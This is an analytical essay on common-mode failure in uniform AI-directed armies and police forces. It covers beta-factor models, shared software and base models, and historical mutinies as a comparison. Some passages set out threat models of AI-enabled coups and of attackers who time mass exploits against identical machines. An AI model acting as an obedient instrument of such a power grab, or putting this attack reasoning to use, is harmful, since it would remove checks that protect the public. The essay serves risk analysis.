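# Common-mode failure in homogeneous AI-directed security forces

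## What an AI-directed security force is and why its units are alike

An AI-directed security force is an army or police force in which AI systems, rather than people, choose or carry out most of what its units do. No such force exists yet, but armies and police are handing some tasks to machines, and they tend to buy those machines in quantity with the same software in each. A force is homogeneous if its units share models, software, hardware or services. Homogeneity creates a risk of what engineers call common-mode failure, in which many units fail in the same way at about the same time because of something they have in common.

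Scharre (2016) argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that people tend to be idiosyncratic and may reach very different conclusions in the same situation. One soldier's mistake can kill many, but thousands of soldiers along a front are very unlikely to make the same mistake together. A flaw in an autonomous weapon's software, however, is probably present in every other weapon of that type, and an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the rest. Scharre concluded that a machine might err less often than a soldier and still be more dangerous to field, because when it errs, the whole fleet may err with it.

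Scharre compared weapons that pick their own targets with weapons that need a person to approve each target, so the human variety in the comparison is only among the people who give approval. Scharre also presents the claim about humans as an observation, without citing any study of soldiers. Soldiers share drills, commanders and rumours, so they may fail together more often than Scharre's comparison implies.

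Armies fight other armies, but rulers also use soldiers and police against their own subjects. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that even dictators rely on soldiers to apply force, civil servants to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going. This dependence spreads power, and people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has been a check on rulers throughout history. AI systems that could replace those people, and were built to follow one person or a small group, would remove that check. According to Forethought, this would require far more capable AI than existed in 2025. It would not require replacing a whole army, however, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening.

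A ruler would value identical machines because none of them hesitates when the others go ahead, but the same uniformity means that one flaw could run through all of them. Forethought notes that if a single AI project's systems design most of a country's military machines in a hurry, they may reuse so much software that a handful of flaws could compromise the majority. Forethought lists mass hacking of military machines among the ways to stage a coup, so it does not treat such flaws as a comfort to people living under that ruler.

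### Programs, models and their flaws

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that people (or, increasingly, AI systems) write line by line, and some of the lines are wrong. According to figures Scharre collected, the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines, and rigorous testing has in some cases reduced that to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at the reduced rates it would have between 2,000 and 10,000 errors.

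Most such errors never matter, but some cause failures under particular circumstances. Scharre recounts that on the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, all the onboard computers of eight aircraft shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the jets. Testing had not caught the fault, and having a different pilot in each aircraft did not prevent the shutdowns.

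Developers make a trained model differently, by showing a system many examples and letting a training procedure adjust its internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military AI systems, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker trained its target-recognition algorithm on more than 800,000 image frames. They point out that this is less than ten hours of footage at cinema speed. Training produces a very large table of numbers, with no line that an engineer could read, find wrong and correct. This makes a model's errors harder to foresee than ordinary bugs. Scharre describes an experiment in which image-recognition networks that generally did about as well as people identified images that looked like static as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence.

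A trained model is a file that can be copied at almost no cost. Each copy gives the same answer to the same input, apart from any randomness the designers build in. Forethought estimated that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of one system. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group, describes how developers now train large general-purpose models and then customise them for particular uses, including military ones. A model customised in this way for many deployed systems is called a base model, and systems that users see as unrelated may share one.

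An update is a new version of a program or model that the maker sends to machines already in service. It can fix or introduce a flaw in all of them within hours.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. A vulnerability may sit in a machine for years before anyone finds it, and an attacker must then work out how to use it. In 2015 two hackers revealed that they had found vulnerabilities in the software of certain cars and developed an exploit that could take over the transmission, steering and brakes remotely while the car was on the road. Once an attacker has developed such an exploit, they can try it on every vehicle with the same software without repeating the work.

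Units that share a flaw fail together only if something triggers it in all of them at once, as crossing the date line did for the F-22s. Otherwise, two hundred robots with the same bug, working on different streets, may encounter the trigger on different days or never. A software update can affect every unit at once, and so can an enemy who has an exploit and chooses when to use it. Engineers measure this shared risk with the beta factor, the fraction of a unit's failure probability that comes from causes affecting all units together.

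### Why buyers want identical units

Given the risk, why would anyone build a force this way? Mostly because it is cheaper and works better on an ordinary day.

Hardware makers learned long ago that building to a shared design saves time and money. *Carmaker model may yield cheaper drone wingmen* (Losey, 2024) reported that the US Air Force's research laboratory hoped to build drones on a common chassis, as the car industry does, to produce them faster and for less money. The savings from sharing are greater for software, because almost the entire cost lies in the first copy. Shield AI, an American company that sells a flight-autonomy package called Hivemind, said in October 2026 that the package had let Honeywell Aerospace reach autonomous flight in six weeks instead of 54, according to Terrill (2026), in *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*. The figure is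 the vendor's own, but a smaller saving could still tempt a buyer. Many buyers of large AI models have little choice but to share. The Belfer Center group notes that smaller states cannot afford the skilled people, computing power and data that a national model requires, but can license a model from one of a few companies.

Testing also favours uniformity. Scharre writes that NASA got the errors in the space shuttle's software down to zero, but the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines of code, and the process required teams of engineers and would be too laborious for programs with many millions of lines. A buyer with a fixed testing budget can test one program much more thoroughly than each of five. So a homogeneous force may well have better software, unit for unit, than a varied one, which is the main reason why buying different machines is a less obvious remedy than it sounds.

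Identical units are also easier to run day to day. Operators and mechanics who have learned one system can work on any unit. When a flaw is found in a force of two hundred identical robots, the owner needs only one repair, tested once. If the robots came from ten makers, the owner would have to track flaws and repairs for each maker, and the most careless maker's robots would stay open to attack the longest.

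Units must also work with one another. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses up hundreds of thousands of drones a month. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says this would be unmanageable without Delta, Ukraine's battlefield-management software. Delta gives units a common picture of the battlefield, keeps their drones out of one another's way and helps them tell friend from foe. The variety of the drones makes this shared software more necessary. Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, has contrasted Delta with America's own fragmented systems when speaking to the Senate.

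### How far automation and sameness have gone by late 2026

Military AI in use today mostly advises people or takes control for short periods. Wood and colleagues describe Israel's Lavender, which ranks people by how likely they are to pose a threat and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. They also describe "last mile" modules that guide a Ukrainian drone to its target after jamming cuts the pilot's link. Systems that would plan a whole mission from a broad goal are still in development, mostly for air combat. In one test, the German company Helsing gave its Centaur software full control of a Gripen E fighter in mock combat against a piloted Gripen, with a person on board to supervise.

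Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, but CSIS counts three to six people behind each small attack drone that hits a target: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, a payload engineer and a commander who makes the decision. CSIS judges that no country has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. Russia has come closest with its V2U drone, but CSIS also calls that drone fully autonomous, so the line between partial and full autonomy is evidently hard to draw. American policy allows for both. The standard in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Australian Army website The Cove, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not specify how much judgement is appropriate. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days.

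Police robots do less. Since May 2026 SUPCON Information has placed 15 of its T2 robots in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, where they gesture in time with the traffic lights, spot riders without helmets and issue warnings. Nearly 50 were at work in about eight cities by August, and SUPCON expected close to 200 by the end of the year, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). The robots move between set positions without remote control, but the police monitor and dispatch them through a central platform. They carry no guns and cannot arrest anyone, so enforcement remains with human officers (Popa, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, 2026). Hangzhou does not depend on a single maker. The patrols at its marathon on 1 November included a robot that DEEP Robotics had based on its DR02 humanoid (Zhang, *Humanoid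 robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*, 2026). Elsewhere a police centre tested two Chinese robots and found them unready for street patrol, according to iProfesional's *Evalúan el uso de robots cuadrúpedos y humanoides en la policía* (2026). They still had the basic routines and movements programmed at the factory, which are a small example of what identical units share.

In armies, the sameness is growing fastest in software, where it is easiest to miss. Companies now sell autonomy software separately from the vehicle, so machines that look nothing alike can run related software. Hivemind, the package that Honeywell used, is also going into the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that are to fly alongside piloted fighters, according to Halldale's *Air Force Awards Contract for Autonomous Aircraft Software*. Military Embedded Systems' *Autonomy software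 to be integrated into uncrewed logistics aircraft* reports that Sikorsky will put its MATRIX software into a cargo aircraft from another company, BETA Technologies. Sea Machines says it has a five-year contract to supply American special operations forces with "drop-in" autonomy kits, according to Seapower Magazine's *Sea Machines gets contract with US Special Operations Forces* (2026). Vendors adapt such packages to each vehicle, so two Hivemind aircraft need not share every fault, though they may have more in common than their shapes suggest.

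The United States, however, has a good deal of variety by accident. CSIS found that every American drone maker ships its own control software, and that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps are each building their own version of a system to connect everything. CSIS considers this variety a defect and wants all the services to use one software layer, owned by the military and open to any maker's drones.

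The Pentagon is moving towards a single headquarters for its drones. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that on 30 November 2026 the officials planning the command set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating. It would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer, and its approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap machines. The planners were also due to direct the services on career fields for robotics. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will have its own component of the command, and that a new unified command still needs authorisation in law. The command could use different software in different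 drones. But its mandate to cut costs and join up scattered systems will expose it to every pressure towards standardisation, and nothing in the published plans gives it a reason to pay for variety.

No existing force is wholly AI-directed, so evidence on how one might fail has to come from partly automated forces like these and from other large fleets of machines that all run the same software, such as cars and office computers.

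## What common-mode failure means and how it is measured

Most of the vocabulary for failures like the F-22s' comes from nuclear power. Reactor designers rely on redundancy, installing several pumps, sensors or computers where one would do, so that the others can carry on if one breaks. If three pumps each fail one time in a hundred, and they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But a flood in the pump room or a mistake in the mechanics' manual could stop all three, and the one-in-a-million figure would then be far too low.

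The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines two related terms in its safety glossary. A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components because of a single event or cause. A common-mode failure is a common-cause failure in which the components also fail in the same way. If a flood short-circuits one pump and chokes another with mud, the pumps have failed from a common cause but in different modes. If both pumps seize because the manual named the wrong oil, the failure is also common-mode.

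Engineers do not agree on the details, and *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that no standard definition exists. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, limits common-cause failure to items that engineers would otherwise consider independent. For common-mode failure, it adopted the IAEA's definition in *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in its online dictionary, Electropedia. IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure*, from a glossary for the drilling industry, also requires that the failures occur within a relatively short time and that none be a consequence of another.

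That last condition excludes cascades, in which one unit's failure causes the next. In lecture slides on dependent failures, Zio (2025) contrasts the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, which was a direct common cause of several failures, with the north-eastern blackout of 2003. In the blackout, components shared a load, so each failure increased the load on the rest and made them more likely to fail. A single point of failure is one part, such as a control room's only power supply, whose loss stops everything that depends on it, even if everything else is in working order.

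### Four sets of ten robots

Suppose a police force has ten patrol robots whose software mishandles leap days. All ten stop at midnight on 29 February. They fail in the same way, from the same cause, and none of them made another fail, so this is a common-mode failure under every definition above. Each robot carries its own copy of the fault, so the force could not prevent the failure by duplicating or guarding a single part. Ten reserve robots running the same software would stop too.

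Now suppose the software is sound, but all ten robots take their orders from one hub, and the hub loses power. The hub is a single point of failure. Definitions differ on whether the robots have also suffered a common-cause failure. Zio counts the failure of a shared piece of outside hardware as a common cause. The IEC definition probably excludes it, because nobody would have considered ten robots on one hub independent. Either way, the remedy differs from the one for the leap-day bug. Buying ten different kinds of robot would not help, but a second hub would keep the robots working, unless it ran the same faulty software as the first.

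A third force loses its ten robots to a malicious program that enters one of them through a flaw in the radio software. Each robot passes the program to the next before the program disables it. This is a cascade, which the drilling glossary's definition excludes from common-cause failure, while the IAEA lists cascading effects among the possible common causes. Distinguishing the two is more useful, because a cascade takes time and the owner may be able to stop it by cutting the links between robots. However, the program could spread only because all ten robots had the same flaw. If the attacker had sent it to every robot directly, the result would have been a common-mode failure, and cutting the links would not have helped.

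The hardest case to classify is one in which a force buys ten robots together, works them equally hard, and finds that their knee joints all wear out in the same month. The International Organization for Standardization definition given in IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures* requires only that the items fail in the same way, even if the causes differ, so the worn knees qualify. Under the IAEA's definition, the answer depends on whether "the same age and the same use" counts as one cause or ten similar ones.

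It seems better to look at how long repairs take. A force that can replace a knee in two days will be short only one or two robots at a time, but one that waits six weeks for parts will have almost no robots by the end of the month, even if each joint wore out independently. So "at about the same time" in a definition of common-mode failure has to mean something like "faster than the owner can repair or replace the units".

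### The beta-factor model

In the 1970s Karl Fleming, an American nuclear engineer, proposed the beta-factor model, a simple way to estimate how often to expect common-mode failures. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026), it is still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics.

Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, start with Q, the total probability that one unit fails in some period. They divide Q into a part from causes peculiar to that unit and a part from causes it shares with the rest of its group. Beta (β) is the shared part as a fraction of the total, so the probability of a shared failure is βQ and the probability of an independent one is (1 − β)Q. The model assumes that when a shared cause occurs, every unit in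 the group fails.

If 10 of the 200 pump failures in a plant's records happened in events that stopped a whole group of pumps, beta would be 10/200, or 0.05. Even a small beta greatly weakens redundancy. With a beta of 0.1, the three pumps that should all fail together once in a million occasions will do so about once in a thousand. A fourth pump of the same kind would hardly help, since the shared cause would stop it too.

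### A thousand machines

In a force of 1,000 machines, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day, an average of 10 fail each day. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results vary from their average, is about 3. A day with 20 failures would be unusual, and a day with 50 would almost never happen.

If beta is 0.1, one tenth of each machine's 1% risk comes from a cause that strikes the whole force, and the other nine tenths comes from causes that affect only that machine. On most days about nine machines fail. On one day in 1,000, or roughly once in three years, all 1,000 fail. The average is still about 10 a day, because that one day adds 1,000 failures to the about 9,000 on the other 999 days.

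| Beta | Failures on an ordinary day | All 1,000 fail together | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10 | practically never | about 3 |
| 0.01 | about 10 | once in 10,000 days | about 10 |
| 0.1 | about 9 | once in 1,000 days | about 32 |
| 0.5 | about 5 | once in 200 days | about 70 |
| 1 | none | once in 100 days | about 100 |

The standard deviations follow from a general formula. Let n be the number of machines, p the probability that any one of them fails, and r the correlation between the failures of any two, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

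np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The first part, np(1 − p), is the variance for independent machines, here 9.9. The part in square brackets accounts for each machine's correlation with the n − 1 others. If r is 0.1, the bracket is 100.9, so the variance rises to about 999 and the standard deviation to about 32. In the beta-factor model, r is almost equal to beta when failures are rare, because two given machines hardly ever fail on the same day unless the shared cause occurs.

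Because the formula multiplies r by n − 1, even a very weak correlation matters in a large force. With 1,000 machines, a correlation of only 0.001 doubles the variance, yet it is too small to detect by comparing two machines. If failures are independent, doubling the force from 1,000 machines to 2,000 reduces the standard deviation from 31% of the average number of failures to 22%. With r at 0.1, adding machines doesn't bring a similar reduction, and the standard deviation is more than three times the average at either size.

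The formula gives the typical size of the swings, but not how often large and small ones occur. If the shared cause arrives on one day in ten and then knocks out each machine with a probability of one in ten, and the machines never fail otherwise, each machine still fails on 1% of days and the correlation between any two is still close to 0.1. But this force loses about 100 machines on roughly one day in ten, and never loses all 1,000. Some owners would much prefer that to a total collapse every three years, but those who need nearly all their machines every day would not.

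Lagos and Ávila compared six failure models with exactly the same dependence between any two components. In systems of 30 components, where half of each component's failures came from events that also struck any given other component, the average number lost in the first event still ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the model.

Engineers can describe the pattern in more detail with the alpha-factor model, which has a separate fraction for failures of exactly one unit, exactly two, and so on. Estimating these fractions takes far more data than engineers usually have. According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), there is generally a lot of information about a component's total failure rate but very little about failures it shares with others. For a force of 1,000 machines, most of the thousand fractions would be guesses.

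### From pumps to programs

Fleming's model suits hardware because two pumps from the same factory differ slightly in their castings and bearings and wear at different rates, so most of their failures are independent. Lagos and Ávila put typical betas for well-designed redundant equipment at about 1% to 10%, and higher where the components share surroundings, design or maintenance.

Analysts seldom have enough shared failures to estimate beta by counting them, so they often estimate it by grading the equipment. In one scheme that Shorthill and colleagues describe, an engineer grades eight features, including separation, testing and safety culture, from A (poor) to E (ideal). Each grade is worth a set number of points, and beta is the total divided by 51,000. The worst grades give a beta of 0.3, a maximum the scheme's designers chose to fit the values in the engineering literature.

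Software does not wear out, and every copy of a program has the same defects, so one copy can fail alone only if it meets a trigger that the others do not. If all the copies received identical inputs, every failure would be shared and beta would be 1. In practice, beta is lower because the machines differ in location, sensors and mechanics. Shorthill and colleagues therefore made a separate scale for software that goes up to 0.999. The grades for diversity and for input similarity account for nearly half of the maximum score.

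In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, an overlapping team, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), applied both scales to a digital system for shutting down a reactor. The system had eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions, and inputs could vary between divisions. For causes affecting all eight processors, the team estimated a beta of 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software. For causes affecting only the pair within a division, the betas were 0.123 and 0.568. Adding the betas for each type of failure shows that shared causes account for about 17% of each processor's hardware failure probability and 99.7% of its software failure probability.

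These figures are engineers' judgements, not counts of real failures, and the software scale allowed such high values only because its designers expected them. The method also gives at least one odd result. Another set of processors in the same system ran the same software on the same inputs, so one would expect nearly all of their software failures to be shared. The calculation puts the share at only 57%, because the analysts scored one group instead of adding the scores of two. The reasoning about triggers is therefore a better basis for expecting a high software beta than the 99.7% figure.

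The same reasoning implies that a robot force would have different betas for different faults. A leap-day bug meets its trigger in every robot at once, so its beta is 1. A vision model that mistakes umbrellas for rifles in low sunlight will fail only in robots that meet an umbrella in low sunlight, so the beta for that fault is much lower. Any single beta for the force's software is an average over faults as unlike as these. (Separately written programs can share faults too, but that calls for different models.)

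A system with a high beta can still have a low risk of failure, because beta measures the share of failures that have a common cause, not the number of failures. In the study by Bao and colleagues, the shutdown system as a whole had a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million, compared with 4.3 in a million for an older analog version. More than 95% of the new system's failure probability came from the chance that the control rods would jam, which is a mechanical common-cause failure. Shared software failures contributed very little.

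Suppose the owner of the thousand machines installs a single, thoroughly tested program in all of them. This cuts each machine's daily risk of failure from 1% to 0.01%, but every remaining failure is shared. Beta rises from 0.1 to 1, yet the whole force now collapses once in 10,000 days instead of once in 1,000. A buyer who spends the entire testing budget on one program accepts a higher beta in the hope of fewer collapses, and may well get them.

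### Where the model stops being useful

The buyer would have trouble finding out how likely the force is to collapse. A force that collapses once in 1,000 days on average has about a 69% chance of going a year without a collapse, so one year without a collapse is very weak evidence of safety. To be 95% confident that collapses happen less often than once in 1,000 days, the buyer would need about 3,000 days without one, or more than eight years. The software would have changed many times by then, and each new version could have introduced new faults.

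The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that uncertainties in this kind of modelling can also lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. For a new kind of machine with no record of shared failures, it is hard to know whether an estimate is too high or too low.

Analysts also have to know what the units share. They begin by listing groups of components that have something in common, such as a design, a manufacturer or a maintenance procedure. The version of the model that Shorthill and colleagues use allows one component to belong to several groups, each with its own beta. A robot could be in one group with every robot that runs the same vision model and in a smaller group with the robots from its own depot. But analysts can't assign a beta to a group they haven't thought of. If two rival makers had adapted the same base model or bought the same radio software,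 and the buyer never learned of it, the buyer's analysts would treat the two makes of robot as independent.

The model's most serious limit for a security force is that it treats the shared cause as random. This is reasonable for pumps, because floods occur regardless of when a pump failure would do the most harm. But an attacker with a working exploit can choose when to trigger the failure, so a one-in-1,000 chance each day no longer describes the risk. The chance is close to zero until the attacker acts, and then close to one. If failures were random, a force that had to work on one particular day, such as the first day of an invasion or the day of a march on the presidential palace, would have a 99.9% chance of avoiding collapse that day, but an attacker would choose that day to trigger the failure.

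An attacker's exploit may not work on machines that are switched off or have already been updated, and once it is used, the owner may learn what to repair. The attacker therefore has a reason to save it until a single use would be enough, so a long period without shared failures may be even weaker evidence about an enemy's exploits than about ordinary bugs.

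## Whether human soldiers and police fail independently

Scharre claims that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake together, but mistakes are only one way a human force can fail. Soldiers also flee or surrender when they are losing, and they sometimes defect by refusing orders, deserting or changing sides. Defection is the greatest threat to a ruler who depends on soldiers and police, and it is also the failure least likely to occur independently from one person to the next.

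### Mistakes and routs

Scharre is mostly right that soldiers make mistakes independently. A sentry who misreads a shadow in one town doesn't influence a sentry in another, and the two differ in eyesight, training and sleep. But soldiers who can see and hear one another also copy one another. On the night of 11 July 1943, 144 American transport planes crossed the coast of Sicily to drop paratroopers behind their own army's lines. German aircraft had bombed the beaches that day, and when the transports appeared, one American machine-gunner opened fire. Within minutes, gunners along the shore and on the ships were firing too. They shot down 23 of the planes and badly damaged 37.

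The gunners' failures shared a cause, since they were on edge and many had not heard that the planes were coming. The first shots then set off the rest. This is close to the kind of failure Scharre expects from machines, although it ended the same night and stayed within one stretch of coast.

In a losing battle, units depend on their neighbours more directly. The enemy can surround a battalion whose neighbours have fled, so its commander has good reason to retreat even if the battalion is in good order. The 2003 blackout spread in a similar way.

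Units may also share a weakness. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) describes Iraq's Popular Army, a party militia that grew to perhaps 650,000 during the 1980s war with Iran. It had little training and few heavy weapons, and it frequently collapsed when the Iranians attacked, who took many prisoners. The Republican Guard, which had better weapons and training, did not share those weaknesses, and Iraq's leaders used it to restore broken defences.

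### Why one defection leads to another

A battalion that mutinies alone can expect severe punishment, but it will probably escape punishment if the rest of the army mutinies too, so its best choice depends on what the others do. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives a simple mathematical model of such choices, in which a person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. The paper mainly discusses riots but also applies the model to strikes, and the model fits mutinies just as well.

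Suppose an army has 100 battalions, and each will mutiny once a certain number of others have. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The battalion with threshold 0 mutinies first, then the battalion with threshold 1 joins it, then the battalion with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have mutinied. Now suppose the battalion with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead. The first battalion still mutinies, but no other will join after only one mutiny, so 99 stay loyal.

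The second army differs from the first only in having one slightly more cautious battalion. This raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51, and a survey of morale could hardly detect the difference. Yet a historian might call the first army rotten and the second loyal. Granovetter warned that it is hazardous to infer what individuals wanted from what the group did.

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of units that have defected by step t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or less. Then

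r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 out of 100. If the standard deviation is 12, the rule gives about 4 defections in 100. If it is 13, practically everyone defects, because the wider spread puts just enough units at the low end to bring over those in the middle. And if every unit had a threshold of exactly 25, none would ever move.

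Variety among people makes soldiers less likely to misjudge the same target together, but it does not always protect a force, because it also supplies the instigators and early followers that a mutiny needs to spread.

The spread takes time, however. If news of each mutiny took an hour to reach the other battalions, the last of the original 100 would defect 99 hours after the first, or a little over four days. If the ruler used the first day to replace the threshold-30 battalion with one that would never defect, 30 battalions would defect and 70 would stay, but it would be difficult to know which battalion to replace.

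### Broadcasts and hidden opinions

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist, studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, including seven in Ghana that he researched using hundreds of hours of interviews. According to *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Good Authority's review of his book, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the other officers are doing, rather than as a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. Plotters try to seize the main radio station because a broadcast can persuade officers that nearly the whole military already backs the coup.

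Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019) quotes an interview in which Singh stressed that everyone must hear the message at once and know that everyone else has heard it. He thought social media doesn't achieve that.

A plotter may need only a false report to spread a mutiny through the whole army of 100 battalions. In the version where only one battalion mutinies, suppose the others hear falsely that two have. Both battalions with threshold 2 then join, which brings the true number to three, and the remaining 97 follow one after another.

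Real officers may be harder to fool. In April 1967 about 120 Ghanaian soldiers led by a lieutenant captured the radio station in Accra and announced they had taken power, but the rest of the army did not follow and the coup failed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, another review of Singh's book, treats this as a case where loyalty seems to have mattered more than coordination.

Expectations can also keep an army together. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models officers who want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived an attempt, everyone knows that it is fairly strong. Officers may then stay loyal however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to stay loyal, so their loyalty is correlated just as their defection would be.

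Rulers would like to know their soldiers' thresholds, but soldiers have good reason to hide them. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that people who dislike a government tend to conceal it while the opposition looks weak. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public stand against the discomfort of pretending. As the opposition appears to grow, siding with it becomes safer. Those who dislike the government most openly oppose it first, and others follow.

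In one version of the model everybody publicly supports the government, yet a belief that slightly more than 20% back the opposition would be enough to bring everybody over to it. (Kuran weights people by influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region.)

Kuran's chief example is Iran. The shah had an army of 700,000, and in September 1977 the CIA judged his position very secure. Sixteen months later he had fled. Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that the shah would fall. He told his followers to appeal to the soldiers' hearts rather than attack them, even if the soldiers fired on them.

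The theory's obvious weakness is that nobody can observe hidden opinions in advance. Almost any sudden collapse fits the theory afterwards, and almost any quiet army could be either loyal or about to collapse. The theory is a good reason to distrust forecasts of loyalty, but it offers little help in improving them.

### Three armies that fell apart

In early 1917 the regiments that normally protected the Russian tsar in Petrograd were at the front, and Kuran notes that most of their replacements were new recruits who shared the mood of the city. On 23 February, by the calendar Russia then used, several crowds happened to be outdoors at once, including people queueing for food, 20,000 locked-out workers, women marching for Women's Day and off-duty soldiers. When the authorities sent troops against the protesters over the next few days, the regiments fell apart.

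About 10,000 soldiers had mutinied by the morning of 27 February, more than 60,000 by that evening and some 170,000 by 1 March. The tsar abdicated the next day. According to Kuran, the British ambassador had reported three days before the dynasty fell that there were some disorders but "nothing serious". The millions of soldiers at the front did not join the mutiny that week, and most stayed in their trenches for months afterwards.

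Afghanistan's government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on its payroll in 2021, though many of them did not exist and were listed so that commanders could collect their pay. The Taliban began taking rural districts in May, often by negotiating surrenders with local commanders and elders. They captured their first provincial capital, Zaranj, on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August, so the government's forces failed over several months, not just in the last ten days.

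The garrisons shared many of the same problems. The Americans were withdrawing their air support and the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft, and many soldiers were short of pay, food and ammunition. Each surrender also made the next garrison less willing to die for a government that seemed finished. Even so, some commando units fought to the end, and opponents of the Taliban held out in the Panjshir valley until September.

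The Syrian army weakened slowly, then collapsed in less than two weeks. After the 2011 uprising, tens of thousands of soldiers deserted or changed sides, mostly alone or in small groups, but the core of the army fought on for 13 years. On 27 November 2024, rebels from the north-west advanced on Aleppo and took most of the city within three days. They captured Hama on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December, while soldiers threw away their uniforms and went home.

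President Bashar al-Assad had decreed a 50% pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December, which suggests he knew that low pay was one of the causes. Another cause was outside his control. Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had rescued him before, but his soldiers knew that all three were now occupied with other wars.

### Armies that split or held

Many mutinies stop well short of collapse. After a costly offensive in April 1917, soldiers in about half of the French army's divisions refused at some point that spring or summer to attack again. Historians' estimates of active participants start at about 25,000, in an army with around two million men at the front. Most mutineers were willing to go on defending their trenches, so the army could still defend itself even though it had lost much of its ability to attack. The Germans did not exploit the mutinies. The new French commander,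 Philippe Pétain, improved food and leave and postponed large offensives. Military courts passed more than 500 death sentences, and the army carried out a few dozen of them. By August the French were attacking again at Verdun.

In Iraq in 1991, the units that rebelled and the units that stayed loyal were in different regions. After the defeat in Kuwait, parts of the regular army near Basra turned on Saddam Hussein, and much of the local population joined them. Quinlivan estimates that the revolt spread north along the highways at slightly more than 100 kilometres a day at first, and took six days to get from Basra to Karbala, just south of Baghdad. Foreign radio stations reported the revolt, often inaccurately, but it spread at about the speed of travellers carrying news.

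Baghdad never rose up. At least two Republican Guard brigades were there, the police stayed at their posts, and many residents owed their jobs to the government. Quinlivan adds that the rebels had killed officials' families and security men who surrendered, which may have strengthened the loyalty of people close to the regime. Fear of revenge can keep a whole secret police force together, much as unpaid wages can cause a whole infantry division to fall apart.

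In more recent protests, security forces have stayed almost entirely loyal. In Belarus in August 2020, after Alexander Lukashenko claimed about 80% of the vote in a presidential election, crowds of 100,000 or more marched through Minsk on several Sundays. Some police officers resigned and posted videos of themselves throwing away their uniforms, but no unit changed sides. In Iran, protests that began in September 2022 spread to every province and continued for months. Security forces killed about 500 people, according to human rights groups, and no unit joined the protesters.

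Nearly all of these police and soldiers may have been loyal, or the few who resigned may have had thresholds of zero and too few others had thresholds low enough to follow them. Granovetter's example shows that we can't tell which from the outcome alone.

### What the databases show

Famous collapses are not typical of what happens when soldiers disobey. *Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies* (Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl, 2025) reports that existing databases list 474 mutinies and the same number of coup attempts between 1946 and 2018. The paper defines a mutiny as a collective revolt by troops who are not trying to seize power. Ordinary soldiers led most of the mutinies, usually over pay, promotion, corruption or poor equipment. Mutinies are less common in richer countries and in those that spend more per soldier, and more common during wars and in larger armies. Even in 2012,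 the worst year, at most one country in eight had a mutiny.

In *Introducing the Military Mutinies and Defections Database (MMDD), 1945–2017*, Johnson (2021) found that more than a third of mutinies involved violence and 6% involved civilian deaths. Schiel, Powell and Faulkner (2022) found that mutinies in Africa between 1950 and 2018 rarely turned into coups, but that coups were more likely afterwards. The typical mutiny therefore looks more like a strike than like the mutiny in Petrograd. Low pay or a bad war still affects many units of an army together, so mutinies are not independent events. Counts of mutinies also do not show what share of each army took part, so they cannot be used to estimate a beta factor for soldiers.

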